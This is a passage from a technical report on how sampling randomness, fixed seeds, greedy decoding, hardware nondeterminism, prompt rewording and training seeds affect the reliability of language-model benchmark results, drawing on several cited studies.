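A perfect record has the same weakness. A task with p = 0.95 will succeed in all of five runs 77% of the time, and its results will then look the same as those of a task with p = 1. But someone who runs the first task once a day with fresh randomness will see it fail about once every three weeks.

| Successes in a row | Chance of this if p = 0.95 | Lowest p not ruled out at 95% confidence |
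|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.86 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.95 |

Five runs can't rule out a success probability barely above one half for any one of the 15 points that GLM-5.1 always passed. The usual estimate of the margin of error can hide this uncertainty because, as Milletarì and Kundu note, it shrinks to zero when every run succeeds or every run fails. The right number of runs depends on how rare a failure the evaluator needs to detect.

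Results from many tasks together give more information about p than the record of any one task. A model with p = 0.95 on a task is nearly twice as likely to fail at least once in 20 attempts as to succeed every time. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on 129 tasks. Even if p were 0.95 on every one of those tasks, we would expect only about 72 perfect records alongside them, and fewer if p were lower. GPT-6 Astra had 231 perfect records, so most of them must come from tasks with p above 0.95. Kimi-K3 had 408 mixed tasks and only 68 perfect records, so all 68 could come from tasks with p of 0.95 or lower. Even for GPT-6 Astra, the counts don't identify which of the 231 perfect records came from such tasks.

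Repeated runs also say nothing about tasks outside the benchmark, or about other wordings of the tasks in it. If an evaluator wants to predict the score on new tasks of the same kind, the variance between tasks counts as well:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{score}] = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}_x[p(x)] + \frac{\mathrm{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{n}\right)$$

where n is the number of runs per task. Treating every run as if it were a new task makes the result look far too precise. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and found a standard error of 7.3 points with the correct formula and 2.5 points with all 400 results pooled. In the earlier example of 500 tasks at 0.9 and 0.1, rerunning the benchmark can shrink the 1.3 points that come from chance within tasks as far as the budget allows. The choice of tasks adds another 1.8 points, which only more tasks can reduce.

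## Fixed seeds and greedy decoding

Suppose a company sends a model the same request 100 times, and the request succeeds with probability 0.9. If the system draws fresh randomness for every call, about 90 calls will succeed, give or take 3. The chance that all 100 succeed is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the system uses one fixed seed for every call, all 100 succeed with probability 0.9 and all 100 fail with probability 0.1.

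| | Fresh randomness | Fixed seed |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes | 90 | 90 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 30 |
| Chance that all 100 succeed | 1 in 38,000 | 9 in 10 |
| Chance that none succeeds | 1 in 10^100 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that a call and its retry both fail | 1% | 10% |

Retrying helps only with fresh randomness. With a fixed seed, the second attempt just repeats the first.

If the company has 1,000 customers who each send this request 100 times, it will record about 90,000 successes in 100,000 calls in either case. But if each customer has their own fixed seed, about 100 customers will get all the failures. If all the customers share one seed, the request will either work for everyone or fail for everyone.

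Freezing also makes testing easier, because a request that has worked once will keep working until the configuration changes. One test is therefore enough, whereas with fresh randomness a single test misses a 10% failure rate nine times in ten. But if an update changes the configuration and the new one amounts to an independent draw, 9% of customers will find that a request that always worked now always fails, and another 9% will find that one that always failed now always works.

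### When greedy decoding fails every time

Greedy decoding freezes the outcome too, but p(x) doesn't tell us how likely that outcome is to be right. On the karate question it was right every time although 89% of samples were wrong. It can also be wrong every time on a task that sampling usually solves, as in this invented example with three possible first tokens:

| First token | Probability | Probability of its likeliest continuation | Probability of that whole text | Final answer |
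|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 | always wrong |
| B | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 | always right |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | always right |

Sampling at temperature 1 gives the right answer 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always starts with A and always fails. The most probable text starting with B is more than twice as likely as the text greedy decoding produces. The greedy answer therefore represents neither the model's average case nor its best case, and in this example it also differs from the answer the model gives most often when sampled.

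Failure becomes gradually more likely as the temperature falls. If we apply the temperature to the first token only, the success probability is 60% at temperature 1, 54% at 0.5, 21% at 0.1 and zero at 0.

Long answers can also fall into endless repetition. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that about a fifth of greedy answers from two small models ended in a word-for-word loop. They also measured how much the question still influenced the text by comparing each token's probability with and without the question in the prompt. For one model, the average absolute difference in log probability fell from 0.0998 before the loop to 0.0012 inside it, where the model was mostly continuing its own repetition.

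Sampling can escape from a loop because it sometimes picks an unlikely token. If each token in the loop has a 99% probability, sampled text has less than a 1% chance of staying in the loop for another 500 tokens, whereas greedy decoding will stay in it until the length limit. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* accordingly advises developers to raise the temperature to at least 0.1 if a model's output never ends.

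Jiang and colleagues trained both models on small sets of mathematics questions, repeated each training run with four training seeds, and tested the results on six benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 0.6 gave average scores within 1.7 points of each other. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, greedy decoding lowered the average by 12 to 18 points when training used a selected subset of questions. It also widened the spread between training seeds from 0.4–1.0 points to 2.7–9.6. (The full results include one spread of 1.7 with sampling and one of 2.0 with greedy decoding, both outside those ranges.)

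Jiang and colleagues blame the loops, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. DeepSeek's greedy answers were limited to 12,288 tokens and its sampled answers to 32,768, so a long but correct answer might have counted as a failure only under greedy decoding. Qwen had the same limit for both. Loops alone also don't guarantee a lower score. Before training, Qwen looped about as often as DeepSeek on the training questions, yet its benchmark average was higher with greedy decoding than with sampling.

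The wider spread of the greedy scores is harder to dismiss. They used one answer per question while the sampled scores averaged four, but that difference can at most double the standard deviation, which more than doubled in nine of the ten training set-ups. The individual figures are rough because each set-up had only four seeds, but a developer who tested only one of these models with greedy decoding could easily have been several points off.

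### A seed that failed almost everything

The five-task grid included a hypothetical seed that failed nearly every task. A real case may have turned up in Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*. Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits, so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Prejzner tested how this affects three Polish-language models on 67 tasks that require them to call software tools. Most of the experiment used greedy decoding, but Prejzner also ran the largest model, Bielik-11B, at temperature 0.7 with three sampling seeds:

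| Tasks solved, out of 67 | Greedy | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 54 | 8 | 49 | 48 |
| 3-bit weights | 48 | 13 | 43 | 51 |

The average over the three seeds is 35 tasks at 8 bits and 36 at 3 bits, far from the result of any seed. At 8 bits, seed 1 fell 40 tasks short of the others, which ordinary bad luck can't explain. Many tasks must have failed together, because if the 67 tasks succeeded or failed independently, the standard deviation of the total would be at most 4.1 tasks.

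Prejzner calls this "an observation, not a finding", because it rests on three seeds. The results at the two precisions are also not independent confirmations, since they share the model's origin, the tasks and the seeds.

Many of the failures involved the format of the model's tool calls. Prejzner estimated how much this mattered by counting failures with formatting errors as successes. If all of them counted, seed 1 would have solved 52 tasks at 8 bits, but 30 of those failures also had other faults. Counting only the failures with no other fault lowers the total to 22. Formatting was therefore part of the problem, but perhaps not all of it.

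The test program also reset the model to the same seed at each step, so every step of every task began with the same sequence of random draws. Prejzner points out that this was true of all three seeds, so it can't by itself explain why one of them collapsed. But it might explain why the damage was so widespread, because a draw that produced a bad token in the standard wrapper around a tool call could spoil that wrapper repeatedly. Running the test again with more seeds, with and without the resets, would show whether this is right.

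### Why temperature 0 still varies

Hosted systems often give different outputs on repeated runs, although this report has so far treated a frozen system as repeating itself exactly. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues sent the same multiple-choice questions to five models, all now old, ten times each at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some of the eight tasks, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by up to 15 percentage points in accuracy.

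The results for individual questions varied even more. On 100 questions of college mathematics, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o had a median score of 69%. It was right at least once on 88 questions but right all ten times on only 44. Mixtral-8x7B was right at least once on 75 questions and all ten times on 3. Atil and colleagues extracted the answers with hand-written rules, so some of the variation may come from answers in an unexpected format. For many of these questions, p(x) was evidently between 0 and 1, even though the settings should have made it exactly 0 or 1.

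The variation begins with rounding. BF16, a common 16-bit number format for language models, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, and near 1 its neighbouring values are about 0.0078 apart. If 0.0016 and 0.0027 are added together and then added to 1, the total rounds up to 1.0078. The total stays at 1 if they are added to 1 one at a time, because each is small enough to be rounded away. The order of addition therefore affects the result, and a model adds up long lists of numbers for every token.

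Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, from which this example comes, measured the consequences. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes (the number of requests the machine handles at once). These are the standard deviations of the score across the 12 set-ups on AIME 2024, the mathematics competition with 30 questions:

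| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 6.00 points | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 1.30 points | 0 |

FP16 is a 16-bit format whose steps are eight times finer than those of BF16, and FP32 uses 32 bits. The two DeepSeek models vary more because they write long chains of reasoning, which have more places to diverge. The standard deviation of 9.15 points is about what a model would have if it had an even chance of getting each of the 30 questions right. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the standard deviations in BF16 were only 0.8 to 1.6 points.

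A rounding error can change a greedy answer only if two tokens are nearly tied for first place. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so greedy decoding chose a different word and the rest of the answer followed from it. The first two probabilities imply that the tokens' scores differed by 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so if the scores were in that range, a single rounding step could have caused the change.

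A graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects a common explanation of why the order of addition would change between identical requests in ordinary text generation. According to that explanation, the processor splits the work among many parallel threads, which finish in an unpredictable order. The post quotes Yuan and colleagues' version as an example.

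Thinking Machines blames the batch size instead. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can do a whole sum by itself. That would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so the program may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results, which changes the order of addition. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers, but a customer controls only their own request. For that customer, the traffic on the server is a random input that can change with each call.

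Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and the hardware, and their findings fit this explanation because both can change the order of addition in a repeatable way. A small test by Atil and colleagues also fits it. They ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual speed-ups and got identical results each time.

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which programmers call batch invariance. Thinking Machines tested it by sending one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The standard software produced 80 different texts, while the batch-invariant version produced the same text every time. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* reports that the 1,000 texts from the standard software were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and 8 another.

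Batch invariance slows inference. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, it increased the time for one job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on the same method. Yuan and colleagues instead propose storing the weights in 16 bits but doing all the arithmetic in 32. This makes near-ties much less likely to flip, but the order of addition can still vary. Even in FP32, some of their scores varied by a few tenths of a point.

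Greedy decoding may give different outputs for identical prompts, even on a machine with no other users. Prejzner's benchmark contained pairs of tasks with identical prompts, and greedy decoding gave identical output in only 100 of 180 pairs. But when Prejzner later reran 80 other attempts, all 80 gave exactly the same output as before, even with different driver software. Prejzner suggests that the output may depend on where in a run the machine processes a prompt. If so, the variation is repeatable, but a user who sends the prompt at a different point in a run can still get a different answer.

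Numerical noise is also a poor substitute for sampling. It changes the model's choice only when the top tokens are nearly tied, and how often it does so depends on the hardware and server traffic rather than on the model's probabilities. Ten runs at temperature 0 can therefore show that a task is unstable, but they don't estimate how often the model would succeed at it under sampling.

### What providers promise

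Customers of hosted models have never had a firm guarantee of repeatable answers. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting along with a fingerprint, a code identifying the server's configuration. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched, customers could expect mostly identical outputs. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warned that even then some variation was not uncommon.

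OpenAI still offers the fingerprint but now marks it as deprecated, like the seed, so customers may also lose their way of noticing server changes. A developer points out in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI's newer interface has no seed setting. Google Cloud still offers a seed but promises only a best effort, and it describes temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic".

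A company that needs exact repetition therefore has two dependable options. It can run an open model on its own machines, with batch-invariant software and a fixed seed, or it can save an answer and reuse it.

### The dispute over exact reproducibility

Thinking Machines treats variation at temperature 0 as a fault that engineers should fix. Scientists need to repeat each other's experiments, and Techzine, a trade publication, adds that companies can debug and test a system more easily if it gives the same output for the same input. An auditor who asks why a system rejected a particular loan application also needs repeatable output, because a rerun that approves the application doesn't explain the rejection.

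Exact repetition also matters in reinforcement learning. Many methods assume that the model learns from its own answers. If the program that generates the answers rounds differently from the program that trains the model, the answers come from a slightly different model, and training can become unstable. Using identical arithmetic in both programs removes this mismatch.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a language model is a probability distribution over answers, and that a single repeatable answer hides most of it. A task with a success probability of p = 0.9 will look perfect under about nine out of ten fixed seeds, and an evaluator who tests only one of those seeds will never see the 10% of runs that fail. They also worry that developers will tune their models to produce one approved answer per question, and that rare harmful answers will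 go unnoticed.

They accept exact repetition for debugging, for regression tests (checks that an update hasn't broken anything) and for reinforcement learning, but object to making it the default. They distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism means getting exactly the same output every time. Distributional reproducibility means each kind of output appears at the same rate, whatever the hardware and traffic. Semantic stability means the meaning stays the same even if the wording changes.

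Their main evidence on robustness comes from 17 models, most of them now old, and four language tasks. They compared accuracy on altered versions of the questions with accuracy on the originals. For DeepSeek, accuracy on the altered questions was 76% to 81% of the original level with greedy decoding and 85% to 93% with sampling, depending on the task. However, the sampling figures come from a majority vote over ten answers and the greedy figures from a single answer, so sampling's advantage may come from the vote. A fair test of the effect of randomness would compare the greedy answer with a single sampled one.

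A stronger reply from supporters of exact reproducibility is that repeatability doesn't require greedy decoding. With batch-invariant software, an evaluator can run a task with seeds 1 to 100 and publish the list. Anyone can then repeat each run exactly and debug the failures, and the share of successes still estimates p(x).

Joshi and colleagues could answer that few people will pay for 100 runs if one run always gives the same reassuring result. Exact repetition also doesn't help a customer whose frozen answer is wrong, or a user who words the same question slightly differently. These are good reasons to test many seeds and to be careful about freezing a deployed system, but not to keep the numerical noise. Joshi and colleagues themselves want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than this noise.

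The two sides are partly answering different questions. An auditor has to repeat the exact run to find out what a system did on a particular day, but needs many sampled runs to find out how often it would do the same again.

### Majority voting

An operator can also do the averaging inside the system. With majority voting, also known as self-consistency, the system samples several answers to each request and returns the most common one. Suppose there are only two possible answers. With five independent votes, the system is right if at least three of them are:

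$$P_5 = p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

| Success probability of one answer | Five votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | nearly 1 |

Voting helps on tasks that the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. If the model solves half the tasks in a benchmark with probability 0.6 and the other half with probability 0.4, the average score stays at 50% however many votes the system takes, but the result on each task becomes more predictable.

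With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each, a vote over enough samples will almost always pick the right one. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, so it suits a sum or a multiple-choice question better than a letter to a customer.

The votes have to use different random draws. Five copies of a greedy answer, or five answers from the same seed, are the same vote repeated five times. An operator who wants repeatable results can give each vote a different fixed seed. Each customer's outcome is then fixed again, but for the request with p = 0.9, the share of customers who get a failure every time falls from 10% to just under 1%. The system costs about five times as much to run.

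As the number of votes grows, the result depends less on which seeds the system draws and more on p, the average success rate of a single answer. If a prompt update raises p from 0.45 to 0.55, the success rate of the majority vote rises from 41% to 59% with five votes and from 16% to 84% with 101. Every seed shares this steep step at p = 0.5, so it remains visible in the average.

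## Variation between wordings when decoding is fixed

Greedy decoding or a fixed seed makes a system repeat its answer only when the prompt is identical, and different users rarely type identical prompts. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" mean the same thing but produce different token probabilities, so they can fall on opposite sides of a cliff, with one answered correctly and the other incorrectly. If one wording in ten fails and users choose wordings at random, about a tenth of them will get a wrong answer even with everything else fixed, and a user who rewords the request every day will get one occasionally.

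In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, most of them now old, for this effect using deterministic decoding. Rewording the questions typically changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 points. But the most common result across wordings differed from the result for the original wording on up to 23% of a benchmark's questions.

Some of these changes were to or from declining to answer, which the factual tests labeled separately. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, Qwen-3 1.7B's result changed on 22% of questions, although it got only about 1% right. Nearly all of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

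### The accessibility of a question

A larger study by the same group, published in October, counts only right and wrong. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, define the accessibility of a question q as

$$A_q = \Pr_{f \sim D_q}\left[Y(f) = 1\right]$$

where f is a wording drawn from D_q, a distribution of reasonable wordings with the same meaning, and Y(f) = 1 if the model answers that wording correctly. The rest of the configuration stays fixed. Accessibility is the counterpart of the success probability p(x), with wordings in place of seeds.

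The true D_q is unknown, so the study approximated it with rewordings by GPT-4.1-mini, which was told, for example, to reorder the clauses or sound more casual. A rewording was kept only if it shared no more than 80% of its words with the original, other language models judged the meaning unchanged, and a separate program found that the two versions implied each other. This left 106 to 902 questions per benchmark, with a median of 7 to 10 wordings per question.

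More than twenty models took part, 18 to 21 of them on each benchmark in the main comparison, with greedy decoding. A question is reliable for a model that answers every tested wording correctly, absent for one that answers none correctly, and brittle for one that answers only some correctly. These are the medians across models:

| Benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Reliable | Brittle | Absent |
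|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 55.0% | 23.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 37.0% | 12.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 23.6% | 6.6% |
| BFCL (calls to software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 23.5% | 15.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 19.7% | 2.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.0% | 93.5% |

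The shares in a row may not add up to 100% because each share is a separate median. SimpleQA has few brittle questions only because these models fail nearly every question.

A model's result on a question's original wording can be a poor guide to how it handles other wordings. Of the GSM8K problems that the median model failed in their original wording, it solved 64% under at least one other wording and 28% under most of them. On TruthfulQA, the median model failed at least one other wording of 65% of the questions it got right in their original wording.

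The labels also depend on how many wordings the evaluator tries, because extra wordings can move a question into the brittle group but never out of it.

### Rewording compared with resampling

Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and drew five answers per wording at temperature 0.7, to separate the effect of wording from that of sampling. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness significantly more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% within the same wording. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got about 1% of questions right.

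The direction of this result was never in doubt. Let p_f be the success probability for wording f, and A the average of p_f over wordings. Two answers to the same wording disagree with probability 2E[p_f(1 − p_f)], and two answers to independently chosen wordings disagree with probability 2A(1 − A). The difference is

$$2A(1-A) - 2\,\mathrm{E}_f[p_f(1-p_f)] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_f(p_f)$$

which cannot be negative. What the experiment adds is the size of the effect. The rates for Qwen-3 8B imply that wording accounts for about three fifths of the variance in its result on a given question, and sampling for the rest.

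Trying five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success (pass@k) by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five attempts succeed (pass^k) by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Evaluators usually calculate both metrics from repeated runs of one prompt, so they underestimate what a user can achieve by rewording and overestimate how consistent the system is for users who phrase things differently.

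Numerical noise has a smaller effect. When Faghih and colleagues reran the whole GSM8K test with greedy decoding, 1.2% to 2.3% of results changed. Because each question has several wordings, these changes altered the estimated accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of questions. Some of the 20% of GSM8K questions that count as brittle may therefore do so because of noise.

### Equal averages and opposite rankings

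Access@k and Reliable@k are pass@k and pass^k computed over different wordings instead of repeated runs. A question with accessibility a contributes 1 − (1 − a)^k to the Access@k average and a^k to the Reliable@k average. As with repeated runs, two models with the same mean can rank in opposite orders on the two measures. For example, suppose that on a four-question benchmark a narrow model has accessibilities of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0, and a broad model has 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Both average 0.6.

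| | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Access@2 | 0.66 | 0.805 |
| Reliable@2 | 0.54 | 0.395 |
| Sum for k = 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Access@5 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Reliable@5 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

For two attempts, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the mean, because 1 − (1 − a)² + a² = 2a for any accessibility a. If two models have the same mean, the one with the higher Access@2 therefore has a lower Reliable@2 by the same amount. The identity doesn't hold for k = 5, where the sums are about 1.23 and 1.15.

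Proposition 1 in the paper gives a condition under which two models rank in opposite orders on Reliable@k and Access@k for every k. The condition uses the reliability curve R(τ), the share of questions with an accessibility of at least τ. The area under this curve is the mean accessibility. Suppose two models have the same mean accessibility and their curves cross once, with the narrow model's curve lower to the left of the crossing and higher to the right. Then, for every k, the narrow model's Reliable@k is at least as high as the broad model's, and its Access@k is no higher.

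The proof looks at the area between the two curves to the right of a point t:

$$H(t) = \int_t^1 \left[R_{\text{narrow}}(s) - R_{\text{broad}}(s)\right]ds$$

H is zero at t = 1, and also at t = 0 because the means are equal. Moving left from 1, H grows until the curves cross and then shrinks back to zero, so it is never negative. For any smooth function φ of accessibility,

$$\mathrm{E}[\varphi(A_{\text{narrow}})] - \mathrm{E}[\varphi(A_{\text{broad}})] = \int_0^1 \varphi''(t)\,H(t)\,dt$$

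The function a^k bends upwards, so φ'' is positive or zero and the narrow model does at least as well on Reliable@k. The function 1 − (1 − a)^k bends downwards, which reverses the result for Access@k.

Among 118 pairs of real models with mean accessibilities within 2 points of each other, 62 pairs (53%) swapped places between Access@5 and Reliable@5. Given the identity for k = 2, near-ties should often swap. Most of these swaps were small, and both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 pairs. The largest swap was between two old models on MMLU. Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama-3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5, though their means differed by at most 0.1 points.

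Updates to a model can cause similar shifts. Turning on reasoning in six sizes of Qwen3 lowered MMLU accuracy by only 3.0 points on average. But it made 25% of questions more accessible and 32% less accessible, and the reliable share fell by 10.9 points. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 6.2 points of accuracy while its reliable share fell by 4.4 points, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed that fewer questions worked for every user.

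### How many rewordings an estimate needs

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for benchmark scores averaged over rewordings. An estimate is reliable if it has at least a 90% chance of falling within one percentage point of the average score over all possible rewordings, and the variance must be estimated with the same precision. To find how many rewordings this takes, an evaluator runs a cheap reference model on 100 random rewordings of the benchmark and treats the result as the truth. The evaluator then draws smaller random subsets of these 100 to find the smallest size that meets the standard, and tests every model on that many rewordings.

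The number of rewordings needed to estimate the average score depends on the model and the benchmark. If scores vary between rewordings roughly as a normal distribution, about 11 rewordings are needed when the standard deviation is 2 points and about 68 when it is 5 points. Lior and colleagues found that the number for Llama-3.1-8B was also enough for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so researchers may be able to use a small model to find the number for an expensive one. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, followed their approach with up to ten versions of each of 222 questions.

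Ten versions of each question may be enough to estimate a benchmark's average accessibility, but the estimate for any one question is much less precise, with a standard error of up to 16 points. Faghih and colleagues found that they could estimate the average with the same compute as one ordinary run by testing two wordings of half the questions. On five of the six benchmarks, this method estimated mean accessibility about as precisely as accuracy. The exception was MATH-500, which had only 106 questions.

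### Test settings and marking

The operator's template and the marking method can also change results. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions, using greedy decoding throughout, under 26 settings that varied the option order, the prompt format and the way of reading off the answer. The score of gemma4-31b ranged from 31% to 89%. On average, 85% of a model's correct answers under the standard setting became wrong under at least one other setting. In an otherwise identical template, gemma4-31b came first under all six option orders when the options were labelled with letters, and qwen3-14b did when they were labelled with digits.

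The method of extracting the answer affected the scores most. In 24 settings the model wrote its answer, and in the other two the program picked the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability. Chatbot users never encounter the second method, so the full range of scores is wider than the variation they would see.

Parupudi also reports that questions with unstable results account for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. A gap spread evenly over all questions would give a similar figure, because in each neighbouring pair, 91% to 98% of the questions had unstable results for at least one of the two models.

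Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring, which can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. They tested seven older models with 12 prompt templates. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 points with the usual automatic scoring but only 0.5 points when another language model judged the answers.

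That is strong evidence that averages are steadier than earlier work suggested, but it doesn't show how much results on individual questions vary. When people marked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions got the same mark under all 12 templates, and 52% did on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Hua and colleagues see this as a high level of agreement, but the variation in the remaining questions still matters to a user who depends on one of them.

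### Neighbouring programming questions

Changing a number in a request can also turn success into failure. *Turbulence* (2023) introduced a benchmark of programming questions, such as "return the sum of all even integers from index 1 to index 8", made from templates with adjustable values. The questions from one template form a neighbourhood and should be about equally hard, though they are not equivalent.

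In *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson tested 22 older models on 60 neighbourhoods of 100 questions, with five attempts at each question. At each temperature setting, every model had between 19 and 52 neighbourhoods in which it solved some questions but failed at least one other on all five attempts. In one neighbourhood, the task was to count the parts of a matrix that contain a given number of integers. Llama-3.1-405B succeeded on all five attempts when the number was 107 and failed all five when it was 111. In one of the failures, its code counted only the nonzero entries.

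Luck can also produce such cases, even though they look like isolated gaps in a model's ability. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of 100 neighbouring questions, it would fail any given question five times in a row about 3% of the time, and the chance of this happening on at least one question would be 96%. At temperature 0, the five attempts are often nearly identical, so five failures provide little more evidence than one. The evidence for isolated failures is strongest when a model solves nearly all the neighbouring questions at its default temperature.

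### Whether the rewordings are equivalent and typical

If a rewording changes the meaning of a question, a different answer isn't a fault. In their October check for such changes, Faghih and colleagues had people compare 1,072 pairs of wordings from three of the six benchmarks, leaving out MMLU, MATH-500 and BFCL. The human judgement matched the automatic filter for 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. The group's July study reports 92% to 98% agreement on about 1,250 pairs. These figures don't show how often two people would agree with each other.

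With seven to nine wordings per question and an error rate of 2% or 3% per wording, about one question in seven would have at least one faulty wording if the errors were spread evenly. Faulty wordings can't explain a brittle share of 55% on TruthfulQA, but together with numerical noise they could explain a good part of the 20% on GSM8K. In the July study, rewording lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, possibly because the rewordings lost or blurred information or because the models had seen the original problems in training.

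It is also unclear how well the rewordings represent what real users write. Faghih and colleagues argued in July that their results understate real variation, because users write more messily than a language model instructed to preserve every detail. That is plausible, but the results could also overstate it if most users choose from a few common phrasings that models handle well, because the study gives unusual phrasings the same weight as common ones. The October paper acknowledges that its wordings are not a sample of what users write, and suggests weighting them by how often people use them.

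The filter removed near copies, so the remaining wordings all differ noticeably from the original. The brittle shares therefore measure how often results differ between distinct phrasings, not how often changing a comma or swapping in one synonym would change the result.

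## Differences between models trained from different seeds

All users of a model share the same training seed, and none of them can change it, which makes it the clearest case of frozen randomness. A customer can change an unlucky sampling seed or reword a request that happens to fail, but neither is sure to help if the fault lies in the weights.

### One bit in one weight

Training amplifies tiny differences in initial weights. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier 100 times, each time changing only one randomly chosen initial weight to the next number the computer can represent. The standard deviation of accuracy across these runs was 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.26 when all sources of randomness varied.

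On the 10,000 test images, 0.21 points is about 21 images. Yet two copies gave different labels to about 1,060 images on average, so many individual results changed even though the score stayed steady. The same one-bit changes did not alter any of the predictions of a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

Recording the training seed is not enough to reproduce a model, because rounding differences in the low-level software, which no seed controls, produced about as much variation as new initial weights did. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had already found that models differing only in their seeds could score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on stress tests.

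### Steady averages in language models

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. The standard deviation of the final scores was 0.12 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, and 2.04 points on COPA, which has 100. We would expect roughly this from self-averaging over questions.

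Models trained from different seeds agree much less on individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. It measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ended up at about 0.5. On a four-option test where the models use each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Much of the disagreement may come from guessing, since the largest of these models has only 410 million parameters.

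Only two of the 50 runs had clearly unusual accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. A developer would probably notice such a spike before shipping the model.

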